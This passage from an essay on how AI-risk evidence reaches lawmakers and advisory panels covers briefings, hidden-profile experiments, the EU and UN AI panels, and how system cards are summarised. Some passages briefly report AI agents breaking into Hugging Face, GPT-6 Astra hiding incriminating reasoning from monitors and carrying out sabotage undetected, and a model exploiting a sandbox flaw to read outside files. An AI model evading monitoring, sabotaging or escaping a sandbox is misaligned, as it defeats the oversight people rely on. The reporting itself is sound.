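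One in three of the parliamentarians García Martínez and her colleagues met agreed to support the campaign publicly. lgonza (2026) and a co-author later put the number of supporters at 125 by May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed its statement after a meeting. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, gives a similar figure, about one in two, and reports that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026.

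The apparent rise from a third to a half does not show that the briefings improved. The later figure excludes people who already supported the cause, and AI risk was receiving more press coverage by then. The later assessment also discloses a conflict of interest. Its writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and ControlAI could comment on a draft.

ControlAI had no control group, so nobody knows how many parliamentarians would have signed without a briefing. Those who accepted an invitation may have been unusually interested in AI. García Martínez reasonably treats signatures as better evidence of support than polite remarks, but a signature doesn't measure comprehension. The statement they signed combines experts' warnings, a claim that superintelligence would endanger national security and a call for binding regulation. Someone could sign mainly because they wanted regulation,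 without following the argument about extinction.

Ministers seem to hear mostly from industry. lgonza and a co-author counted 314 AI-related meetings with industry at the UK's technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1, and ControlAI had no recorded meetings with the department. The records cannot show what anyone learned, but a minister with that schedule would have had far more chances to question companies than to question their critics.

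### Closed briefings in Congress

The US Senate held several large private briefings on AI in 2023. In July, defence, intelligence and White House officials gave about 70 senators a classified briefing that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer called a "candid, wake up call" (Defense Daily, *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says*). In September, Schumer brought technology executives to the first of a series of forums (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*).

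A participant in the forums told Fortune (2023) that the senators were well informed and asked strong questions, including about explainability, which is how well people can understand why an AI system gives a particular answer. About 80 congressional staffers were taking notes. This account is one guest's impression of a meeting closed to the press and public.

The forums did not lead to major legislation. Earlier working groups and committees on AI produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. Senators may still have learned from the forums, because a well-informed Congress can disagree about what to do.

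Congress reacted much more visibly in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members called for urgent action. A policy adviser quoted by Hindustan Times said it was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. That may be true, but Congress had already held many briefings and hearings on AI. Coxon may have stood out because he had worked at Anthropic and gave up his shares to speak.

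Many of the reactions were about Coxon as a source. Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether he had coordinated with campaign groups, while Coxon said the decision was his own. Cruz also called the prospect of AI-enabled nuclear or biological threats "scary stuff", so a decision-maker can doubt a source and still agree with part of what the source says.

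A senior Democrat told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI because it would save their staff from having to study the subject in depth. Relying on the committee would be a formal version of cue-taking, and it could work well if the committee understood the evidence and passed on its reasons.

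A sceptical senator would have had little reason to expect a balanced discussion at the private briefing of 16 September. Senator Bernie Sanders's invitation referred to the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, according to Curi. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI; and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. John Kennedy was the only Republican senator who attended, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026).

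The meeting had no transcript, so the public record is what people said afterwards. Senator Elizabeth Warren said there were only minutes left to gain meaningful control over AI agents. Kennedy described a risk that AI would improve itself until it was an independent species rather than a tool. Hinton also talked to reporters about AI designing better AI, so Kennedy may have picked up the idea at the briefing. His remark shows that he could repeat the idea, but not whether he could explain how AI might improve itself this way or how likely that was.

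Press reports of Hinton's comments show how quickly a claim can change. When asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He said separately that many researchers expected superintelligence in "only a few years". Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* combined the two statements, which made him seem to predict superintelligence within about a year. A legislator relying on memory could make the same mistake.

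The briefing's effect on legislation is almost impossible to isolate. Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence a week later (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026), but he had announced it before the briefing, including at a rally-like assembly in Washington the previous day (KPCW, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, 2026). Senators from both parties were also preparing a separate AI safety bill by 10 September (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026).

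Hours after the briefing, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass a bill requiring off switches in advanced AI models. He argued that acting before Congress understood the technology could kill innovation. His objection isn't evidence that the briefing failed, since he was not among those reported as attending and may already have held this view.

Participants' accounts of a closed briefing can also conflict. After a classified Pentagon briefing on defence strategy the same month, two Republican senators disagreed about it. Jim Banks said it had "answered all my questions", while Kevin Cramer called it "dodge and punt", according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*. Both were describing their own satisfaction, and outsiders cannot judge the quality of the answers without a record.

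Public hearings leave a record that staff can use to check later accounts of what a witness said. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, speaking for five minutes and submitting a longer written version. In the talk, he put the chance that AI companies would automate their research by the end of 2028 at about 50%, and said this was a personal guess (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). If a senator later repeats the figure as a forecast of catastrophe, staff can check it against the testimony.

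Private briefings can provide some of the same protection if the speaker leaves behind a short written version. Legislators may well want one, since parliamentarians usually asked to keep the press articles that García Martínez took out during her meetings.

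## Advisory panels

A decision-maker who hears from one expert depends on that person's knowledge and judgement. An advisory panel can draw on many experts, but this helps only if they tell each other what they know and the decision-maker hears what they concluded. Experiments show that groups often overlook facts that only one member knows. A joint statement can also hide the members' disagreements.

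### From members' knowledge to the minister

Panel members bring knowledge from their own fields, discuss it and agree on a text. A chair or chief adviser then explains that text to the decision-maker. Suppose a panel is considering a test in which a model misbehaved in 6 of 200 runs. One member has read the logs and knows that a single badly worded task produced all six failures.

If that member never mentions the task, the panel will treat the failures as a general tendency of the model. If the member mentions it but colleagues are unsure what to make of it, the panel may agree to write only that "the results should be interpreted with caution". The chair, who has ten minutes with the minister, might leave out even that, and the minister is unlikely to ask about a task that nobody has mentioned.

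### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose a health minister asks three experts whether hospitals should start using a new AI model now or wait six months. All three know the same four facts in favour of starting now, for example that the model makes fewer mistakes than the current software. Each also knows two facts in favour of waiting that the others don't know. The security specialist, for instance, knows about an unfixed software flaw and a recent break-in at the developer.

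| Who | Facts for starting now | Facts for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Security specialist | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6 |
| Doctor | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8 |
| Statistician | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9, 10 |
| All three together | 4 facts | 6 facts |

If the ten facts are equally important, waiting is the better choice by six to four. But each expert has seen four facts for starting now and only two for waiting, so each arrives in favour of starting now. They could agree within five minutes, and each would take the others' agreement as confirmation. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because nobody can see which option is better until the experts pool their information.

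Discussion may not solve the problem, because a fact that three people know has three chances of coming up. Suppose each expert has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know then has an 87.5% chance of coming up, compared with 50% for a fact that only one knows. On average, the experts would mention 3.5 facts for starting now and 3 for waiting, so the discussion would still seem to favour the worse option. They would each have to mention more than about 63% of the facts they know to reverse this.

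In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) gave this explanation for why groups fail to pool information, and added that people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. They tested it on psychology students at Miami University in Ohio, who met in groups of four to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight positive attributes, and the other two had four each.

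In *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021), groups of students chose among three candidates. In some groups, every member read all the information about each candidate. In one of the other conditions, each member read only two of the best candidate's eight positive attributes but all four of a rival's, although the group together had the complete information. The best candidate won in 83% of the groups whose members had read everything, but in only 18% of the groups that had to pool what they knew.

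Later experiments had similar results. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 of them and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups did better when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew, but meeting in person rather than by computer made no reliable difference. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much unshared information its members discussed.

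These experiments do not show how often real panels get the wrong answer. The researchers arranged the facts so that everyone's first impression would be misleading, and outside the laboratory the widely known facts may usually support the right answer. The participants were also mostly students, who had just read about the subject and had no expertise to contribute.

Coffeng and colleagues ran the same kind of test with 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who make such decisions for a living. In 47 groups of three, they chose among three candidates for a management post. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the other two each had four strengths and six weaknesses. Each board member saw only part of this information, which made the best candidate look worse than the others. When eight board members saw the complete profiles beforehand, all eight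 chose the best candidate.

Only about a fifth of the groups chose the right candidate, whereas choosing at random would have been right a third of the time. Groups mostly chose the candidate that most of their members had preferred before the discussion, yet the board members were satisfied with how they had reached their decision. As with fluent lecturers, people's sense that they understood was a poor guide to whether they were right.

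The task was harder than a real board meeting in some ways, because the board members had to memorise their information and hand it back before the discussion, and nobody told them that their colleagues had read something different. Members of an AI advisory panel know that a biologist and a security specialist have different expertise, but they may still not realise which of their own facts the others don't know.

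### Delphi and other structured procedures

About half of Coffeng's groups followed a procedure intended to improve the discussion. Some listed the pros and cons of every candidate, and in others each member had to argue for a different candidate. Both kinds of group felt they had weighed the pros and cons better, but they did not make better choices. The comparison included only 23 groups with a procedure and 24 without, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

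The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, replaces most of a panel's discussion with rounds of private answers. Experts first answer a question, usually with a number. A facilitator then sends everyone the group's answers without names, often with the reasons for them, and the experts revise their own. After two or more rounds, the facilitator reports the average or median. Because the answers are anonymous, members can't defer to the most senior or confident person.

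Delphi seems to be somewhat more accurate than open discussion. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments. In five studies, Delphi groups did better than groups that simply talked, while in one they did worse and in two about the same. Delphi groups also did better than the plain average of people's separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and the same in two. These counts don't show how large the differences were.

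In a larger experiment, reported in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task* (2011), Graefe and Armstrong asked 227 people to estimate ten percentages that had known answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the methods. Delphi beat face-to-face meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight. Participants nevertheless preferred talking in person, so a panel that let its members choose the procedure would probably choose a meeting.

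Nobody in that experiment had special information, so the experiment did not test whether Delphi solves hidden profiles. If the three experts advising the health minister sent in only their votes, the facilitator would report a unanimous preference for starting now, and the six facts that favor waiting would never come up. Delphi can help in such a case only if members also send their reasons, including reasons against the option they prefer.

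Before the first meeting, a panel could ask each member to write down what they know that the others probably don't. The secretariat could circulate the combined list without names, and the chair could go through it before anyone says which option they favour. This procedure follows from the experiments on unshared information, but it would need testing on real panels.

### Legislators discussing each other's bills

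Political opponents may have more to learn from each other than allies do, because they talk to each other less. Zelizer, who ran the experiments on briefing legislators, also tested this idea. A caucus of 16 first-term state legislators from both parties proposed 45 bills they were willing to present to one another. A staff member then randomly chose one bill per legislator for discussion.

Legislators learned which bill they would present only after the meeting had begun, so the choice of bill could not affect who came. Nine legislators attended, which left 25 bills, nine of them chosen for discussion. The sponsors explained what each bill would do and answered questions about its cost and how it fitted with existing law. Zelizer then compared support across the whole chamber for the nine chosen bills and the other 16.

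| Legislators | Cosponsored bills not chosen | Effect of choosing a bill, percentage points | Voted for bills not chosen | Effect of choosing a bill, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's party | 9.6% | 0.0 | 97.8% | 2.0 |
| Other party | 3.9% | 4.4 | 67.7% | 35.2 |

Discussion nearly closed the cosponsorship gap between the parties. The increase in cosponsorship came largely from legislators of the other party who attended the meeting. They cosponsored 38% of the bills chosen for discussion and 10% of the rest.

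The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The 95% interval for the 4.4-point effect runs from about −0.5 to 9.3, and the result was significant only on a one-sided test. The estimated effect on votes comes from only eight bills and is too large to take literally, because adding 35.2 points to 67.7% would give more than 100%. The difference was 10 points before Zelizer adjusted for how far each legislator's views were from the sponsor's. Discussion had no detectable effect on whether bills passed or were amended.

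As in the briefing experiments, Zelizer measured support rather than comprehension. The legislators also heard about each bill from its sponsor, and they had picked bills that seemed suitable for a bipartisan audience.

The caucus also discussed a bill that was not part of the experiment, in which a Democrat proposed requiring booster seats for children up to age 12. The bill passed both chambers, and most Republicans in the house voted for it. After conservative activists objected to the new regulation, the legislature recalled the bill from the governor and killed it, with about two-thirds of the house now opposed. Nobody at the caucus had warned that this might happen. Better discussion can bring out what members know, but a panel also needs members or outside witnesses with the relevant knowledge.

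### When people argue about AI risk at length

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, has twice tested whether enough discussion settles disagreements about AI, as an advisory panel might hope. One test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The 169 participants were experts on various threats and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead. They made forecasts alone, debated them in teams and then considered another team's arguments.

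The groups' views hardly converged over months of argument. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The institute then chose people who disagreed even more. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an outside evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

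Neither group changed its views much. The concerned group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The groups expected that learning the answer to one of their best questions would narrow this gap of about 20 points by only one point. They were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI could do serious harm.

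The participants may have understood each other well, but the results suggest that a panel with members from both camps would not reach a common estimate by meeting more often.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar view of what divides the two camps. They used AI models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about forecasts and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but differ on how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

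Podcast guests are not an advisory panel, and the reasons they give in public may differ from their private ones. Still, a minister could learn a great deal from two sentences on where LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree, probably more than from an average of their estimates.

By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts. It found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. This is some reason to doubt forecasts of low risk that assume slow progress. However, people who had been more accurate on near-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the others, so track records could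 not be used to tell which side was right.

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly asks several hundred experts for forecasts about AI. The panel publishes both the median forecast and the spread of answers. Because the experts don't have to agree on a text, officials can see whether their views are moving closer together.

### How an agreed text hides disagreement

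Most advisory panels have to agree on a text, and a vague phrase makes that easier. If five members of a ten-member panel think people could lose control of an AI system within five years, and the other five think this is very unlikely before 2100, all ten could still sign a sentence calling loss of control "a serious possibility".

The signatures can also become a source cue. A minister may trust the sentence because ten eminent scientists signed it, even though they could all sign it only because it was so vague. Their agreement would be far more informative if it were on something that could turn out to be wrong, such as a probability or a date.

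The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists. Its *Preliminary Report* carries a note that the content represents "a broad consensus" and that no member need endorse every point. Readers cannot tell from this note which points some members reject. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticise the panel for smoothing over disagreement. They want it to publish how it defines consensus and handles minority views. Dignum did not oppose creating the panel, and sat on the UN advisory body that recommended it.

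A written report can make disagreement among experts explicit. The second *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026), says that some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others find them implausible.

Officials could fairly reply that they need one usable answer. A minister has to either approve a model or refuse it, and can't split the decision to match the views of 40 scientists. A list of conflicting opinions also lets politicians pick whichever suits them. United Nations University (2025) argues that well-structured bodies that produce a global scientific consensus may help countries deal with new technologies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need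 freedom from political influence to produce credible ones.

The minister needs to know about a disagreement if it affects the decision, but not otherwise. Suppose a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.5%. If half the panel puts the risk at 1% and half at 20%, all the members can recommend the precaution despite the split. But if the precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 5%, the decision depends on which half is right. A single answer would then hide the most important thing the panel can tell the minister. The chair could still give a recommendation, as long as the minister also hears how many members opposed it and why.

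### Scientific advice during Covid-19

During the Covid-19 pandemic, British ministers received much of their scientific advice through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Its members discussed the evidence and agreed on a view, which was recorded in short minutes. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chaired the group and explained its advice to the prime minister and other ministers, so what ministers understood depended heavily on these two people.

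The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, examined preparations before the pandemic. It found that ministers received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and policy options, and did too little to challenge the advice they got. Advisers lacked the freedom to express differing views, and "groupthink" often undermined their advice. The inquiry recommended that people from outside government regularly challenge the evidence and plans.

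The inquiry's second main report, in November 2025, examined decisions during the pandemic. It praised SAGE for giving high-quality advice at great speed, but found that the government had limited SAGE's usefulness by not stating clearly what it wanted to achieve. Scientists can estimate how many infections a measure such as closing schools would prevent, but they can't say whether it is worth doing unless ministers have decided how much they are willing to give up. A panel advising on AI would have the same difficulty if a minister asked whether a model was "safe enough" without saying what level of risk was acceptable.

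Good advice can also fail because the decision-maker misunderstands it. Vallance told the inquiry in 2023 that Boris Johnson had struggled with some scientific concepts as prime minister, and that advisers often had to repeat them. In a diary entry from May 2020, Vallance described Johnson as "clearly bamboozled" after a meeting about schools. These are one adviser's impressions, but SAGE members who were not in the room could not have noticed a misunderstanding.

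Ministers told the public that they were "following the science", which gave scientific authority to decisions that also depended on political judgement. This may have made the decisions harder to question, since anyone who objected could seem to be arguing with the scientists.

### The EU and UN panels on AI

The European Union and the United Nations each created a scientific panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its members in 2026. The EU's panel supports a regulator that can act against companies, while the UN's informs governments in general.

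| | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 40 |
| Main audience | The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities | All UN member states |
| What it delivers | Technical advice and alerts about particular models | An annual report, shorter briefs and up to two updates a year to the General Assembly |
| How members decide | A majority vote for an alert | "Broad consensus" on the *Preliminary Report* |
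| Can members work for AI developers? | No | Yes, if they disclose it |

The EU panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk in the EU, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the AI Office two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. The office can demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or close the alert.

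An alert needs only 31 votes from a panel of 60, so officials can get a usable answer even when members disagree. But the regulation does not require the alert to state how many members voted against it or why, and officials might respond differently to a vote of 31 to 29 than to one of 58 to 2.

The regulation could also create a hidden profile. If a third of the members agree, the panel can ask the Commission to obtain confidential information from a developer. Only the member leading the work and two contributors may see it. If the panel later voted on an alert about the same model, as many as 57 of its 60 members might vote without the most relevant evidence. There are good reasons to protect trade secrets, but the three who have seen the information would need a way to tell the others what it implies.

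The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. The Commission's page on the panel lists the meeting's subjects but no conclusions. The members have signed confidentiality declarations, so outsiders are unlikely to find out what officials learned from it.

The UN panel works more publicly. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, it can prepare briefs on urgent subjects and present its work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments. Its reports are meant to inform policy without recommending any. The UN secretariat helps the panel but does not review or approve its findings.

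The panel's spokespeople and hosts can still present its report as a recommendation. When the *Preliminary Report* came out in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "my message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That was his own conclusion, whereas the report sets out the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early and waiting for proof. An official who remembers only the speech will think the scientists told governments to act at once.

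Something similar happened with the panel's first thematic brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The brief distinguishes what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and does not predict a severe loss of control. The press release, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), explains this too, but it also states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which a reader in a hurry is more likely to remember.

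On the day of its release, several members warned reporters against apocalyptic language, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said people should separate what scientists know from plausible extrapolations, on which experts still disagree. Joelle Barral, another member, said "investing in fear is not that helpful". Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, which builds frontier models, and the EU's rules would bar someone in that position from its panel. This restriction protects the EU panel's independence but excludes people who may know things about the newest models that outsiders don't.

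Agreement between panels may be less informative than it appears because the panels share members and evidence. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU panel and chaired the *International AI Safety Report*. A minister who hears the same warning from all three should ask what each examined that the others did not.

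## Written safety reports and their short versions

Reports on AI models can run to hundreds of pages, so most officials will depend on a short version. In one experiment, people wrote better recommendations from a short card than from a full report. But summaries often omit the caveats and test conditions that readers need to interpret the results.

### From the inbox to a conversation

Suppose a developer emails a report to 100 officials. Forty open it, ten read the page on a particular test, six understand the result and three repeat it correctly to a colleague. If a better subject line led a third more officials to open the report, and the other proportions stayed the same, four would repeat the result correctly. If the developer instead shortened the report so that half the people who opened it read that page, instead of a quarter, six would repeat the result correctly.

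Most studies measure only one of these steps, so their results say little about the others.

| Step | How researchers can measure it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | Clicks, downloads, registrations | The official closes the report after a minute |
| Read | Time spent, or officials' own estimates | The official misreads the result |
| Understood | Questions with right answers | The official forgets the test conditions |
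| Repeated | Comparing notes, speeches or posts with the original | Listeners draw the wrong conclusion |

### What makes officials open a message about AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what gets legislators' attention on AI policy. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices and invited them to a webinar. Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. All three kinds of email came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics.

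Engagement meant clicking on the material, registering for the webinar or attending it. It was 34% higher with stories than in the control group and 28% higher with expert information. The ethical and economic versions did equally well.

These are relative increases, so they don't show how many offices responded. If 5% of the control group had engaged, for example, the figures would be 6.7% for stories and 6.4% for expert information. With about 2,400 offices in each group, stories would have attracted only about seven more offices than expert information. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to prefer either approach.

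Clicks do not measure comprehension, and the experiment did not test what legislators learned or measure their opinions. Schiff and Schiff nevertheless write, in an article about it, that stories "appear to help legislators get up to speed quickly", and they call the stories persuasive. An office might have clicked on the Williams story out of curiosity, or because it looked more interesting than a think tank's home page. In many offices, the person who clicked was probably a staffer.

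Legislatures in states that had not yet passed laws on AI engaged more, as did those with more staff and resources. Schiff and Schiff point out that the latter is a problem for anyone trying to inform legislators by email, since the legislatures with the least access to information may need it most.

Even fewer people respond when an email asks for more than a click. In the earlier trial of an emailed policy brief on farming and nutrition, only about 1% of the people on the mailing lists took part, though many others may have opened the email.

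In the SCOPE (SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement) trial, researchers sent a series of emails with research fact sheets to randomly chosen state legislators during the Covid-19 pandemic. Those legislators then published 24% more social media posts that referred to research evidence than legislators in the control group. This is a stricter measure than clicks, but a legislator can cite a study and still misstate it. Checking the posts against the fact sheets would show how often that happened.

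### How much there is to read

In *Power of Information* (2002), Sorian and Baugh surveyed American state policymakers, who said they read in detail about 27% of the material they received and skimmed about half. These are the policymakers' own estimates and may overstate how much they read. The survey is also more than 20 years old, and email has probably increased the amount of material they receive.

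Safety reports take a long time to read. The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319 pages, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Even Mowshowitz, who reviews each new card in his newsletter, skipped parts of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a single long web page with no page numbers.

| Report | Length | Short version inside it |
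|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Conclusion begins on page 146, references on page 157 | One page of key developments and a three-page executive summary |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 319 pages | An executive summary |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Last listed section begins on page 210 | An executive summary of just over three pages |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | One web page | A seven-point safety overview |

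At 300 words a page and 240 words a minute, an adviser would need more than four hours to read 200 pages. The executive summary of Anthropic's September card, at roughly 1,400 words, would take about six minutes. The adviser would also have to keep up with new cards, because both companies published more in November.

A short safety report does not always summarize a longer one. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in April 2025, was only six pages long, and critics complained that it contained very little information about safety testing. A busy official could easily have read the whole card, but would not have learned about the tests it left out.

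### Where the important findings are

An official who reads only the first page needs the most important findings to be there. OpenAI opens its card for GPT-6 Astra with a change log, followed by the seven-point overview, which it also published separately as *Safety overview*. The overview's first point is that the model has reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

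Five of the other six points describe improvements or safeguards. The remaining one, the fifth in the list, is that monitoring the model has become harder. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Astra controls this reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI discloses the problem in the first sentence of the fifth point, so a reader who skims all seven points will see it, but someone who stops after four will have read mostly good news.

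Anthropic arranges its September summary by subject. It raised its rating of catastrophic risk from alignment problems from "very low" to "low", and reports this at the end of a long paragraph that starts with chemical and biological weapons. Two pages later, it mentions that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

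The evidence behind these statements comes much later. The section on the alignment rating begins on page 42, the section on the sandbox incident on page 96, and the section on tests of evading safeguards on page 131. The summary gives no page numbers, so anyone who wants to check a claim has to look for the right section in five pages of contents.

### A short card compared with a full report

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can do better work with a shorter document. Their card describes an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, precautions, data and accuracy in short phrases and simple tables. It also shows the system's risk level under the EU's AI Act and has a code that links to the full report. The researchers designed the card with help from three focus groups. They removed an early version's icons for different kinds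 of data, partly because many icons would clutter a small card.

The experiment had 235 participants in the United States, recruited online: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts, and 105 members of the public chosen to match the population by age, sex and race. Each person used the card for one imaginary supermarket system and a full report for another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park.

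Each participant then wrote an email of 50 to 250 words arguing for or against the system. Developers and compliance experts addressed theirs to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to whoever had installed the system. Two of the researchers rated each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document its writer had used. The top score required a clear recommendation and varied arguments specific to the system.

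| Group and document | Email quality, out of 5 | Arguments per email | Time taken | Preferred this document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, report | 2.17 | 2.61 | 7 min 40 s | 42% |
| Developers, card | 3.53 | 3.53 | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts, report | 2.31 | 2.95 | 9 min 55 s | 42% |
| Compliance experts, card | 3.59 | 3.26 | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public, report | 1.91 | 1.57 | 6 min 34 s | 30% |
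| Public, card | 2.92 | 2.34 | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The card raised email quality by about 0.9 to 1.3 standard deviations, depending on the group, and people finished 17% to 25% sooner. In the meta-analysis of reading and listening, readers outscored listeners on inference questions by only 0.36 standard deviations. Developers and compliance experts gained at least as much from the card as the public did, so the benefit was not limited to people who find technical documents difficult.

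Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers scored the emails. They gave the highest marks to emails that covered topics such as risks, data, benefits and precautions, and the card has a section on each. A participant who copied one point from every section could score well without understanding how the points were related. The raters had also helped develop the card, so they might sometimes have recognised its wording in an email.

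The experiment did not test comprehension, so it shows that people used the information better, but not that they understood it better. A participant might have written a convincing email about facial recognition while misunderstanding what its accuracy figure meant. Researchers could check this by asking participants how many customers in every thousand the system would probably fail to recognise.

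The report was also wordy and had few visual aids, so a better-designed one might have narrowed the gap. But it was harder to beat in another respect, because it was far shorter than 200 pages and covered the same subjects as the card. The experiment therefore compared two presentations of much the same content, whereas cutting a system card to three pages means leaving most of it out.

Some participants worried about what the card had left out. One developer said "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues recommend using cards alongside detailed reports, especially when an organisation has to prove it has followed the rules.

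Bogucka and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues, who showed non-experts a long or a short version of a card about an AI model. People who saw the short version found it easier to understand but thought the AI itself was slightly less trustworthy. Participants rated the cards themselves, so the first result measures felt understanding. People may have seen the longer document as a sign that the developer had been careful, which would make length a source cue. If so, a developer could gain trust by adding pages that few people read.

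### Different views for officials and researchers

A report can also have more than one short version. *Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 scheme for displaying test results in a common layout, lets readers switch between two views of the same records. Records open in the summary view, which is meant for regulators, policy staff and other non-technical readers. The research view adds the settings and scoring rules.

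If a developer has not published the settings for a test, the research view lists each missing setting, while the summary view shows "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The summary view also shows who reported the score and includes three short notes, on what the test measures, its main caveat and who it is for.

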